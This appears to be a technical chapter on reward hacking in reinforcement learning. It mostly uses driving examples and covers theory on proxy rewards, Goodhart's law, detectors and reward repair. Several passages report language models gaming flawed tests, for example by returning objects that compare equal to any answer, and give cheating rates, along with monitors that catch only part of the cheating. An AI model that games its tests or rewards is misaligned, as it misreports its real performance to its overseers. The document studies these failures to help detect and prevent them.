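| Merges | 27.0 m/s | 111 s |
| Stops | 28.6 m/s | 124 s |

Stopping one car lowers the average speed less than slightly slowing 20 cars does. Average speed and travel time usually improve together, so the proxy looks reasonable, but when a car never arrives, travel time can get worse even as average speed improves.

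Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change of behaviour a *phase transition*. It matters because designers often test a reward on a small network first. In the merging task, every network below a certain size merges, so a designer could not predict from those results that a larger one will stop merging.

Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable in ways other than changing network size. In Riverraid, they trained agents for longer under the proxy that undervalues smooth movement, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. This proxy did no harm when only network size changed, so a "No" in the table doesn't show that a reward is safe under other conditions.

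In the traffic task, they varied how finely the agent could control a car's acceleration by rounding each command to the nearest multiple of some amount. With finer control, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In the epidemic task, more testing gave the agent better information about infections, but the proxy reward hardly changed and the true reward fell slightly.

### When the flaw did no harm

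The penalty for shooting in Riverraid was harmless for a reason that has little to do with the formula. The proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks shot less, but they flew better, survived much longer and scored points by passing checkpoints. Skill at the proxy happened to be skill at the game. (Some of the agents did find a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game runs on, which earns a high proxy reward for surviving without shooting.)

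Whether two of the cases count as harmful depends on what one accepts as the true reward. In the epidemic, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed signs of trouble, and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because early restrictions without visible need may cause unrest, though a health minister might consider it good policy. With insulin, the larger network reduced the patient's health risk but used more of the drug. At the prices the researchers used, $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than it saved. This is a failure only for patients who can't afford to put health first and have to choose the cheapest treatment.

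The merging car is more convincing, because hardly anyone would defend leaving commuters on a slip road to raise an average.

### Do more capable agents exploit more?

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues argue in *Specification gaming* (2020) that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, so errors in a reward matter more as algorithms improve. The merging car fits this argument, but the car that waited at green lights does not, because waiting scored best only for an agent that still drove badly.

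Most of the newer evidence comes from language models, which developers also train with reinforcement learning, and the results are mixed. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to solve programming problems. The reward was the share of tests that the model's program passed, but the researchers deliberately left the testing software open to three tricks, such as returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. They also ran a complete set of tests that was not used in training.

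In a model with 14 billion adjustable numbers, the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 of training and then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of the model's programs were hacks, which the researchers define as programs that pass at least 80% of the flawed tests and less than 10% of the complete ones. Beigi and colleagues noticed that larger models began to reason explicitly about the flawed reward and how to satisfy it.

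In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found less hacking in larger models. They trained models to answer questions about images and to refuse dangerous ones, using a reward that graded only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusing. A separate, much larger model judged whether each answer was a hack. The hacking rate fell from 42.6% for a model with 2 billion parameters to 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion. But the judge rated more than half of the largest model's answers as worse than before the training.

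Whether a larger model hacks more may depend on how hard the exploit is. Any model can refuse a question, but building an object that compares as equal to any value takes some knowledge of programming. Greater capability also makes the honest solution easier, so the agent has less to gain from cheating. For example, a trick that works 90% of the time triples the reward of an agent that solves 30% of the problems honestly, but lowers the reward of one that solves 95%.

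*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested this second effect by limiting how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner the models went back to cheating. On easier problems, one of the two models never went back. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) likewise found that harder tasks led to more hacking for most of the models and games it tested.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a program could pass only by breaking the instructions. More capable models generally cheated more, as one would expect when honest work cannot pass. GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, cheated on 54% of one set of realistic tasks. But among Anthropic's models, the newer and more capable ones cheated less than an older one, and on simpler tasks a stricter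 instruction cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. These were finished products from 2025 with different training, so capability was not the only thing that varied.

A benchmark can also count an agent's lack of skill as exploitation. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents tests for individual features and kept back a second set that combined the features. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests. The stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden tests, and the largest gaps between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, and some of it clearly was, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But an agent may also fail the hidden tests because it lacks the skill to make the features work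 together.

Reinforcement learning on an exploitable reward doesn't always produce exploitation either. Of the models that went straight into reinforcement learning in *Countdown-Code* (2026), only some learned to cheat. But *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two closely related models from DeepSeek and found substantially more hacking in the one that had been through large-scale reinforcement learning.

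A designer is safest assuming that a reward's results with one agent are weak evidence of its results with the next. A larger network, longer training or finer steering can each let an agent exploit a loophole that earlier agents couldn't, or make a loophole no longer worth exploiting.

### Tracking a second measure

Reward hacking doesn't show in the training reward, which rises just as it would if the agent were learning the task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends recording real measures of task performance separately. For the merging car, that would be travel time alongside average speed. In Beigi and colleagues' programming experiment, performance on the complete tests began to decline around step 100, while hacking did not become frequent until about step 164.

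A simple second measure can expose a misleading score. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes simulated road users whose behaviour an engineer can adjust. An early version scored very well on its speed measure, but most of the vehicles it was adjusting had stalled. The researchers caught this by counting the vehicles that moved less than 10 centimetres per step and comparing average speeds with those in recorded traffic.

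The second measure has to stay out of training. If a designer keeps adjusting the reward until travel time looks good, travel time becomes part of what the agent optimises, and the designer needs a third measure to check the result. The second measure can also be wrong or simply different, as the Tartu cars' apparent red-light violations show.

Averages can hide where reward hacking is concentrated. Yao and colleagues compare the model's answers before and after reinforcement learning and pick out the cases where the reward went up. If hacks are more common among those cases than overall, the model is earning its extra reward by hacking. The same comparison would work for a car. An engineer with a thousand recorded scenes and time to watch only fifty should start with those where the new policy's reward rose most.

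An agent that behaves well on the second measure may still be able to cheat. Beigi and colleagues took a model that was already cheating on flawed tests and switched it to the complete tests, and its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%. When they switched it back, it was cheating regularly again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

### Editing the bad behaviour out

Once an engineer has spotted something undesirable, the next job is to find out whether the reward caused it. The loophole check of Knox and colleagues can settle this, by comparing the return of the recorded drive with that of the same drive without the bad behaviour. There are three possible results, and the cases above supply an example of each. (The penalty for the robot's collision is taken as 1.)

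| Observed | Edited version | Reward as observed | Reward after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car stops on the slip road | It merges | 28.6 (average speed) | 27.0 |
| The robot circles for a minute | It tours the apartment for a minute | 0 | 0 |
| The robot hits an unfamiliar chair | It steers around the chair | −1 | 0 |

In the first row, the bad behaviour earns more reward, so more training will only entrench it. In the second, good and bad behaviour earn the same reward, so the reward leaves out something that people care about. In the third, the better drive already earns more reward, so changing the reward would be a mistake because the problem is that the agent has failed to learn something.

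In the second result, a flaw in the reward made the agent look confused, which is easy to mistake for a learning problem. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated highway car at first only accelerated, and crashed early. After the researchers lowered the reward for speed, the car survived longer but kept changing lanes back and forth when the neighbouring lanes were empty. Staying in lane would presumably have earned about the same reward. The researchers then added a constant reward for driving in the rightmost lane, and the car drove more steadily.

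The calculation has to use the discount factor from training and cover the rest of the drive. If the edited car waits at the light instead of driving around it, the cars behind it will behave differently, so the engineer should run the edited drive in the simulator unless the manoeuvre is simple.

### Wrong reward, poor learning or wrong goal

When a car drives badly, its return shows whether the reward encouraged the bad driving (a high return) or the algorithm failed to find a better policy (a low return), so the return is worth reporting. Of the eight driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely and found to use shaping, three reported the return. Most did not compare their policies by return and instead reported collisions, distances and similar measures. A reader of those papers can see that the car often crashed but can't tell which problem caused it.

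A reference drive can help the engineer find out why a trained agent drives badly. The engineer records a competent human driving, or writes a simple driving script, and calculates the return for that drive. If the reference drive scores higher than the agent, the agent has not finished learning. If the agent scores higher but drives worse, the reward is wrong.

Software errors can look like either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that when an agent does something physically impossible, the engineer should check whether a script can reproduce it, which would point to a bug in the simulator. When learning is unstable or never starts, the engineer should check that every part of the observation is correct. *AI Finds A Way* makes a similar distinction between a flawed reward and an environment with too few constraints, but says the distinction is blurred. The red lights in Tartu could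 count as either. The designers could extend the line across the whole road, which changes the environment, or penalise a car for driving through the intersection on red, as Sisask and colleagues suggest, which changes the reward.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) named this failure. In a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one the reward specifies. For example, it might avoid every obstacle but navigate to the wrong place.

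Suppose a car gets +1 for reaching a marked destination, and in every training map the destination is at the end of the widest road. "Go to the destination" and "follow the widest road" then earn the same return, so training can't distinguish them. If someone moves the destination to a side street, a car that learned the second rule will drive past it, smoothly and safely. The car correctly gets no reward for this.

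*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) demonstrates the effect with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, it had a partner that always took the right order, and it learned to follow the partner. When paired with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed it just as closely and received penalties.

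The robot car that hit unfamiliar obstacles had a more ordinary problem. Its skill failed in new surroundings. The Tartu cars had the same problem in CARLA, where they stopped in the middle of tight turns despite having enough room to continue. Sisask and colleagues suspect that the training map had no turns like these.

| Cause | Return in training | Return in new situations | What the driving looks like |
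|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | High | High, if the loophole is still there | Skilful, but not what people want |
| Poor learning | Low | Low | Clumsy |
| Skill that doesn't carry over | High | Low | Clumsy in new situations only |
| Wrong goal under a right reward | High | Low | Skilful, but heading for something else |

The cases in the first and last rows look the same to a passenger. The return in the new situation distinguishes them, but only if it is calculated with the original reward.

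The distinction matters because a wrong reward has to be corrected, while a wrong goal calls for training situations in which the learned goal and the intended one lead to different behaviour, such as maps with destinations in side streets. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that improving an agent's skills can backfire when its goal is wrong. An agent that plans ahead with a better model of the world makes fewer clumsy mistakes, but it also pursues the wrong goal more competently.

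### Detecting a bad policy without the true reward

All these tests need someone to define a good drive, and in real traffic the true measure may be available late or not at all. Pan and colleagues asked whether a detector could recognise a bad policy by comparing it with a trusted one, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. For the merging task with average speed as the proxy, the trusted policy was a network with only four units in its hidden layer.

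While the unknown policy drives, the detector compares, at regular intervals, the probabilities that the two policies would give to each action in the current situation. The anomaly score is either the average of these differences over the drive or their range, the largest minus the smallest.

Pan and colleagues tried three versions on 74 policies, 38 of which they had labelled problematic. The table shows the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger are two standard measures of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

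| Task and error | Average, Jensen–Shannon | Average, Hellinger | Range, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, wrong scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, wrong concept | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, wrong concept | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every version of the detector performs close to chance on at least one task. The two that use averages do badly on the car that stops on the slip road, which is the clearest case of reward hacking in the study. Picking the best detector for each task would give at least 71% on every task, but an engineer can't know which is best without already knowing which policies are bad.

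The samples are also small. The first row is based on seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which make 21 possible pairs, so the difference between 81.0% and 76.2% is a single pair. One of the researchers labelled the policies, and they left out those that were hard to classify. Leaving these out probably makes the detectors look better than they would in use.

A more basic problem is that the detector measures how much a policy differs from the trusted one, and a policy can differ because it is better. If the trusted car merges timidly, a car that merges well will look anomalous. If designers add the detector's score to the reward, the agent will also be trained to get past the detector.

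When the agent is a language model, another model can read through what it did and look for cheating. Zhong and colleagues tried this on transcripts in which they knew the agent had cheated. The monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on simple programming tasks, but only 42–65% on more realistic tasks involving many files.

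## Why a reward that tracks the task can still fail

Suppose the true reward for a drive is its progress plus its comfort, both measured in points, and the proxy counts comfort at only half its weight. Progress and comfort raise both rewards, so the proxy looks reasonable. Now let training improve a clumsy car in two stages:

| Stage of training | Progress | Comfort | Proxy reward | True reward |
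|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Middle | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| End | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

In the first stage the car gets better at everything, and both rewards rise. By the middle it has reached the limit of what it can do on this road, and can only make more progress by giving up comfort. It loses four points of comfort and gains three of progress, which raises the proxy by 1 but lowers the true reward by 1.

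The two rewards lead to different choices only when giving up a point of comfort gains between half a point and one point of progress. On this road, it gains 0.75. With a comfort weight of 0.8, the proxy would still have been wrong, but the middle policy would have scored 7.2 and the last one 7, so the car would have had no reason to make the trade. The best policy under the proxy switches abruptly when the weight passes 0.75.

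This pattern is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with exams. Students who know more usually get better marks, but if marks matter enough, some will cheat, which raises their marks without adding to their knowledge.

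### Proxies that never reverse the order

Skalse and colleagues asked what a proxy would need for this never to happen. They call two rewards *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ is the expected return under one reward and J₂ under the other. If there is no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*. Ties are allowed. With an unhackable proxy, a change of policy that raises the proxy return can never lower the true return.

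The toy car's true reward takes off half a point for each change of position. The car passes this test if it can use only its 27 fixed policies, because the proxy never ranks two of them in the opposite order from the true reward. Twenty-one of them have the same proxy return, 10, but their true returns are between 5 and 10. The other six leave the road on the second step and return −8 or lower under both rewards.

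It fails once policies can be random. Take a slightly careless car that holds the centre but has a 1% chance at each step of steering left, after which it carries on off the road:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Weave between two positions forever | 10 | 5 |
| Hold the centre, with a 1% chance per step of starting to drift off | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The proxy ranks the weaving car first, and the true reward ranks it second.

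### Why randomness makes such a difference

The *visit count* of an action in a state is the number of times a policy is expected to take that action there, with later visits discounted by γ as usual. In symbols, F(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ], where the sum runs over the steps t at which the car is in state s and takes action a. The expected return is then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

summed over all states and actions. It works like a shopping bill. The policy determines the quantities, the reward determines the prices, and the total is linear in both. The weaving car steers left from the centre at the first, third and fifth steps and so on, which gives a visit count of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.26. Its visit count for steering back is 4.74. Under the true reward each of these steps earns 0.5, so the return is 0.5 × 5.26 + 0.5 × 4.74 = 5.

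Because of this linearity, policies with equal returns lie on straight lines, or on flat surfaces when there are more than two quantities. In the progress-and-comfort example, the policies with a true reward of 8 lie on one line, and those with a proxy reward of 6 lie on another. The lines cross at (4, 4), and in one wedge between them the proxy reward is above 6 and the true reward is below 8. The point (4.3, 3.6) is in this wedge, with a proxy reward of 6.1 and a true reward of 7.9. So is (4.03, 3.96), because the wedge extends to the crossing point. A car that can adjust its behaviour by small amounts in every direction can therefore always find a policy in the wedge. The wedge disappears only if the two lines coincide, and then both rewards rank every policy the same way or the opposite way.

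Skalse and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. In any environment, if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set are equivalent on it. The terms have exact meanings:

- A set of policies is *open* if, for each policy in it, it also contains every policy whose action probabilities differ by a small enough amount.
- A reward is *trivial* on a set if every policy in the set has the same expected return.
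- Two rewards are *equivalent* on a set if they put its policies in the same order.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that there are at least two actions, and that every state is reachable. It covers policies that choose actions using only the current state. It makes no assumption about how the environment responds to the agent.

Every proxy reward ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, with two exceptions. A trivial proxy gives the agent nothing to learn, and an equivalent proxy ranks all policies correctly. A designer can create an equivalent proxy by doubling every reward or adding potential-based hints.

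The theorem applies to the set of all policies because that set contains an open set. It also applies to the policies whose return is within some margin of the best, however small the margin, and to the policies that are nearly deterministic. Training a better agent or reducing its randomness therefore doesn't remove the problem, unless the agent becomes fully deterministic.

The result is more encouraging for finite sets of policies, because a finite set may contain no two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward and any finite set of policies, some proxy is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite. Two policies must tie before their order can reverse, so the reward at the first tie is the proxy they need.

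*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. The condition is needed because, with only two policies, a proxy can only tie them (trivial), order them correctly (equivalent) or reverse them (hackable).

Even with this correction, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and the designer may have written a different one. Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot can clean any combination of three rooms. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives one point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

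### Comparing with a known driver

Unhackability is so strict a standard that almost no useful proxy meets it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose an alternative definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), presented at ICLR 2025. They argue that designers usually have some ordinary behaviour in mind and choose a reward that correlates with success under that behaviour.

Their definition starts from a reference policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy R̃ is *r-correlated* with the true reward R if

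r = E[ (R̃ − m̃)/σ̃ × (R − m)/σ ] > 0

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, with the average taken over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Over these states and actions, m̃ and m are the mean rewards, and σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

Suppose that on a smoother road, a human driver makes four kinds of drive equally often. Treat each drive as a single step to keep the arithmetic simple. The proxy again gives comfort half its proper weight.

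| Drive | Progress | Comfort | Proxy reward | True reward | Share of human drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 25% |
| B | 4 | 3 | 5.5 | 7 | 25% |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5.5 | 8 | 25% |
| D | 4 | 5 | 6.5 | 9 | 25% |
| E | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0% |

Over the human's drives, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.95, which would satisfy most designers. But an agent trained on the proxy will choose drive E every time, for a true reward of 7. That is below the human's average of 7.5, so the agent is reward hacking by this definition.

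The correlation stays the same no matter how bad drive E is. If E also injured a pedestrian and had a true reward of −1,000, the correlation would still be 0.95, because the human never drives that way and so E is not included in the calculation.

An exploit can cause this failure even if it sometimes appears in ordinary behaviour. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers from a language model. Two of them each appear 49% of the time and have true scores of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has a true score of 0.4, but its proxy score is slightly higher than the others'. The proxy and true scores have a correlation of about 0.88, yet optimising the proxy selects the worst answer.

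Whether something counts as hacking now depends on the reference policy. If the human driver had averaged 6.5, drive E would have been an improvement. Skalse and colleagues' definition doesn't need a reference policy, but it applies to pairs of rewards and gives no threshold for calling a particular policy bad.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked their definition on five tasks. In each, the proxy was correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but training on the proxy lowered the true reward below the reference policy's. In the merging-traffic task, the penalty for commuting time grew about 25-fold. But they chose tasks where researchers already knew or suspected that the proxy was exploitable, so the results are evidence that the definition fits known cases, not that most correlated proxies fail.

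### How far the correlation can be trusted

A correlation does provide some protection as long as the new policy stays close to the reference policy. Let g be the gain in proxy return over the reference policy, divided by σ̃, and let h be the gain in true return, divided by σ. (Both returns are averages per step here.) Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

h ≥ [ g − √((1 − r²) χ²) ] / r

The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. For each state and action, we divide the new policy's share of visits by the reference policy's share and subtract 1, then average the results over the new policy's visits. A policy that always chooses drive D makes it four times as often as the human does, so χ² = 4 − 1 = 3.

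The true reward improves by at least the improvement in the proxy minus a deduction for unfamiliar behaviour, all divided by the correlation between the two rewards. The deduction is small if the correlation is strong or the policy has hardly changed.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation. This gives a different bound:

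h ≥ r g − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²)

Here are both bounds for the example, converted back to points:

| New policy | Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | Bound of Liu and colleagues | Actual change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always D | at least +1.02 | at least +1.15 | +1.5 |
| Always C | at least −0.65 | at least −0.61 | +0.5 |
| Always B | at least −0.65 | at least −0.61 | −0.5 |
| Always E | none | none | −0.5 |

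For drive D, the bounds guarantee an improvement even if no one measures the new policy's true reward. Drives B and C have the same proxy reward and are equally common, so the bounds can't be used to distinguish them.

Neither theorem gives a guarantee for drive E, because both require that the new policy only do things the reference policy sometimes does. If the human made drive E once in a thousand drives, the first bound would apply, but χ² would be 999. The bound would then guarantee only that the true reward falls by no more than 9.7 points, which is of little use on a road where ordinary drives score between 6 and 9.

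Designers can build a training method on the bound by penalising the agent for moving away from the reference policy, but this also discourages unfamiliar behaviour that is better than the reference policy's. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked in small grid worlds for a penalty weight that would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe starting policy and a hacking one. In many cases no such weight existed. For example, if the good policy and the hacking policy are equally far from the reference policy, the penalty lowers both scores equally, and the one with the higher proxy reward stays ahead.

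### Running into the limits of what is possible

Neither definition explains why the true reward so often rises before it falls. Karwowski and colleagues explain it with the geometry of visit counts. Each policy's visit counts can be plotted as a point. The points for all policies form a solid with flat faces, and its corners are deterministic policies. A reward is a direction in this space, and training moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

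While a policy is in the interior of the solid, training can move it straight along the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, this also raises the true reward. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid, which is a limit on what any policy can do. Training then moves the policy along the face in the direction that still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

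The car in the opening example takes such a path. From (2, 3) to (4, 4) it moves exactly in the proxy's direction, gaining half a point of comfort for each point of progress. At (4, 4) it reaches the limit, then follows that limit to (7, 0).

As training continues, the proxy rises less steeply along each new face than along the one before. The path therefore makes a wider angle with the proxy's direction and is more likely to lead away from the true reward. This is why a fall in the true reward becomes more likely with more optimisation and is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is smaller.

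Karwowski and colleagues used this picture to work out when to stop training. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, but not in which direction they differ. Training is about to move from policy A to policy B. Some true reward within that angle ranks A above B exactly when

[J(B) − J(A)] / ‖F(B) − F(A)‖ < sin θ × ‖R̃‖

J is the proxy return, ‖F(B) − F(A)‖ is the distance between the two policies' visit counts, and ‖R̃‖ is the length of the proxy's direction within the solid. Training should stop at A the first time this condition holds. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking along the path, no other stopping point on the path has a better worst case.

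The rule gives the right answer for the car when it is applied to progress and comfort instead of visit counts. The angle between the two rewards is 18.4° and the threshold is 0.354. On the way to (4, 4), the proxy gains 1.12 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold, so training continues. From (4, 4) to (7, 0), it would gain 1 point over a distance of 5, or only 0.2 per unit. This is below the threshold, so training stops at (4, 4), which is the best place to stop.

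Stopping can also be a mistake. If the correct weight for comfort were 0.6, the true reward would also be within 18.4° of the proxy, and going on to (7, 0) would raise the true reward from 6.4 to 7. The rule would still stop training, because it is designed to prevent a fall for every possible true reward within that angle. In experiments on small artificial environments, it prevented the fall in every case but lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of environment. That is a lot to lose unless a fall would be very harmful.

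The rule also needs a reliable value for θ. If the real angle is larger than the value used, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from a limited number of expert judgements. Estimating visit counts in a large environment may also take a lot of computation and be inaccurate.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a newer theorem about language models whose developers control the strength of optimisation with a single setting. Under fairly general conditions, as the setting increases, the true reward keeps rising, keeps falling, or changes direction exactly once. If it has risen and begun to fall, a stronger setting won't bring it back up. A developer who can measure the true reward at a few settings could use this to find the peak.

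### How often, and how bad?

A proxy can be hackable and still do almost no harm. If the proxy gave comfort a weight of 0.99, the unhackability theorem would still apply, but a trade that raised the proxy could lower the true reward by at most 0.01 for each point of comfort given up. A car that starts with four points of comfort could lose at most 0.04 in total. Under the definition, this proxy is hackable in the same sense as one that rewards crashing.

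The definition of hackability also counts reversals that no agent is likely to find. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that is supposed to learn to wash dishes but solves climate change instead. That behavior would score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, so it makes the proxy hackable, but it is not a practical concern. They stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

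The theorems don't establish how often this failure occurs, so its frequency has to be measured in experiments. Karwowski and colleagues trained agents on 30,400 combinations of artificial environments, proxies and settings, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. The rewards were random numbers, and the proxies were blends of two such rewards. A different mix of combinations would have given a different percentage, so 19.3% isn't an estimate of how often the failure occurs with rewards that people design for cars.

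How badly a proxy reward fails depends partly on how large its rare errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes three cases. If extreme values of the true reward are more common than extreme errors in the proxy, selecting for a high proxy score remains useful. As extreme errors become more common, selecting more strongly for a high score first stops helping and then does harm. For example, if a faulty sensor occasionally adds thousands of points to a drive's score, the highest-scoring drives will mostly be the ones where the sensor failed.

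Even with a perfect reward, an inaccurate simulator can rank policies in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a counterpart of the unhackability theorem for this case, but also bounds how large the reversal can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the simulator misplaces at most a fraction δ of the probability of what happens next. Then one policy can't beat another by more than δ/(1 − γ)² in the simulator and also lose to it by more than that in the real world. With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, this margin is 0.1 points out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, it is 10 points out of 100, so an agent that looks further ahead needs a more accurate simulator.

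In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, outcome-based proxy produces a catastrophe. They note that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless and that designers can usually correct the objective. In their model, an untrained agent is useless but safe, because doing great damage takes skill. The proof assumes that a very skilled agent with an arbitrary goal would leave people far worse off than an untrained one. Under their conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable, much as the car did best when its training stopped at (4, 4).

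## Repairing a reward, or learning it from people

When a trained car exploits its reward, the easiest fix is to change the formula and train again. Jaritz and colleagues' rally car stopped sliding along the guard rail after they added a term for distance from the middle of the road. This works well when the designer can describe the fault, which is not always easy.

### Revising by hand

Sony's racing agent GT Sophy, which drives in the video game Gran Turismo, had to learn sportsmanship. Cars race close together and sometimes touch, and stewards decide who was at fault under rules that leave them a lot of room for judgement. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, who described the agent in *Nature* in 2022, rewarded it for progress along the track and for overtaking, and penalized it for leaving the course and for hitting walls.

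Three penalties covered contact with other cars. One applied to any collision, whoever caused it. Another applied when the agent ran into the car ahead, and grew with the difference in speed. The third applied to contact that looked unsporting. The first penalty is unfair to a driver who didn't cause the collision, but it doesn't require a formula for blame. An agent can also avoid it by giving way too readily, which loses races.

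In July 2021, a team of top human players beat a team of GT Sophy cars by 86 points to 70. In October, GT Sophy won the rematch by 104 to 52. Between the two events, the developers made small changes to the rewards, but they also enlarged the network, improved the training and chose better practice opponents. The result shows that a hand-written reward can lead to fast racing within loosely defined rules, but the other changes make it unclear how much the penalties contributed.

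Revising a reward by hand only corrects faults that somebody has noticed. It also requires knowing which term to change, and many people who can recognise bad driving do not know that.

### Correcting only the faulty parts

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automated the revision. Their method, *Preference-Based Reward Repair*, keeps the written reward and adds a correction g, so the agent trains on

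r̂ = r_written + g

The correction is a neural network that starts at zero. The method also needs a reference policy, and then repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record several drives by that policy and several by the reference policy.
3. Pair each drive from one policy with each drive from the other, and ask people which of the two is better.
4. Adjust g so that the corrected reward agrees with the answers.

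Step 4 needs a rule that connects returns to answers. The usual one, the *Bradley–Terry model*, gives the probability that a person prefers drive 1 to drive 2 as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two drives. Equal returns give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. The algorithm adjusts g to make the recorded answers as probable as possible.

Many different corrections would fit the same answers. Take the car that stops on the slip road because stopping earns more than merging. If people prefer merging, the algorithm could raise the reward for merging or lower the reward for stopping. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering it, because exploited rewards usually give too many points for something. They add two terms to the quantity that the algorithm minimises:

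- the average of g² over both drives in the pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly
- the average of g² over the preferred drive in the pairs that it ranks wrongly

Here g is the total correction for a drive. Both terms discourage the algorithm from changing rewards that seem right. Their weight shrinks as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so enough contrary evidence can still change those rewards.

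The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks:

| Task | Flaw in the written reward | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic | Uses average speed in place of commuting time | Copies a few drives by a model of human driving | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Gives points for standing at a sprinkler, where dry tomatoes look watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |
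| Insulin | Uses cost in place of the patient's health | Copies a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Pandemic | Leaves out the political cost of restrictions | Copies measures that governments took | 6,241 |

(The insulin task reverses the one of Pan and colleagues, where cost was the true reward.)

After two rounds of comparisons, the repaired reward led to much better policies than a reward learned from scratch in every task except traffic. In the tomato task, two rounds took 722 comparisons, while learning from scratch still produced bad policies after about 1,800. In traffic, the task closest to driving, the two methods did about equally well. But in another test, where the written traffic reward had a different flaw, leaving out speed altogether, one round of comparisons was enough to repair it.

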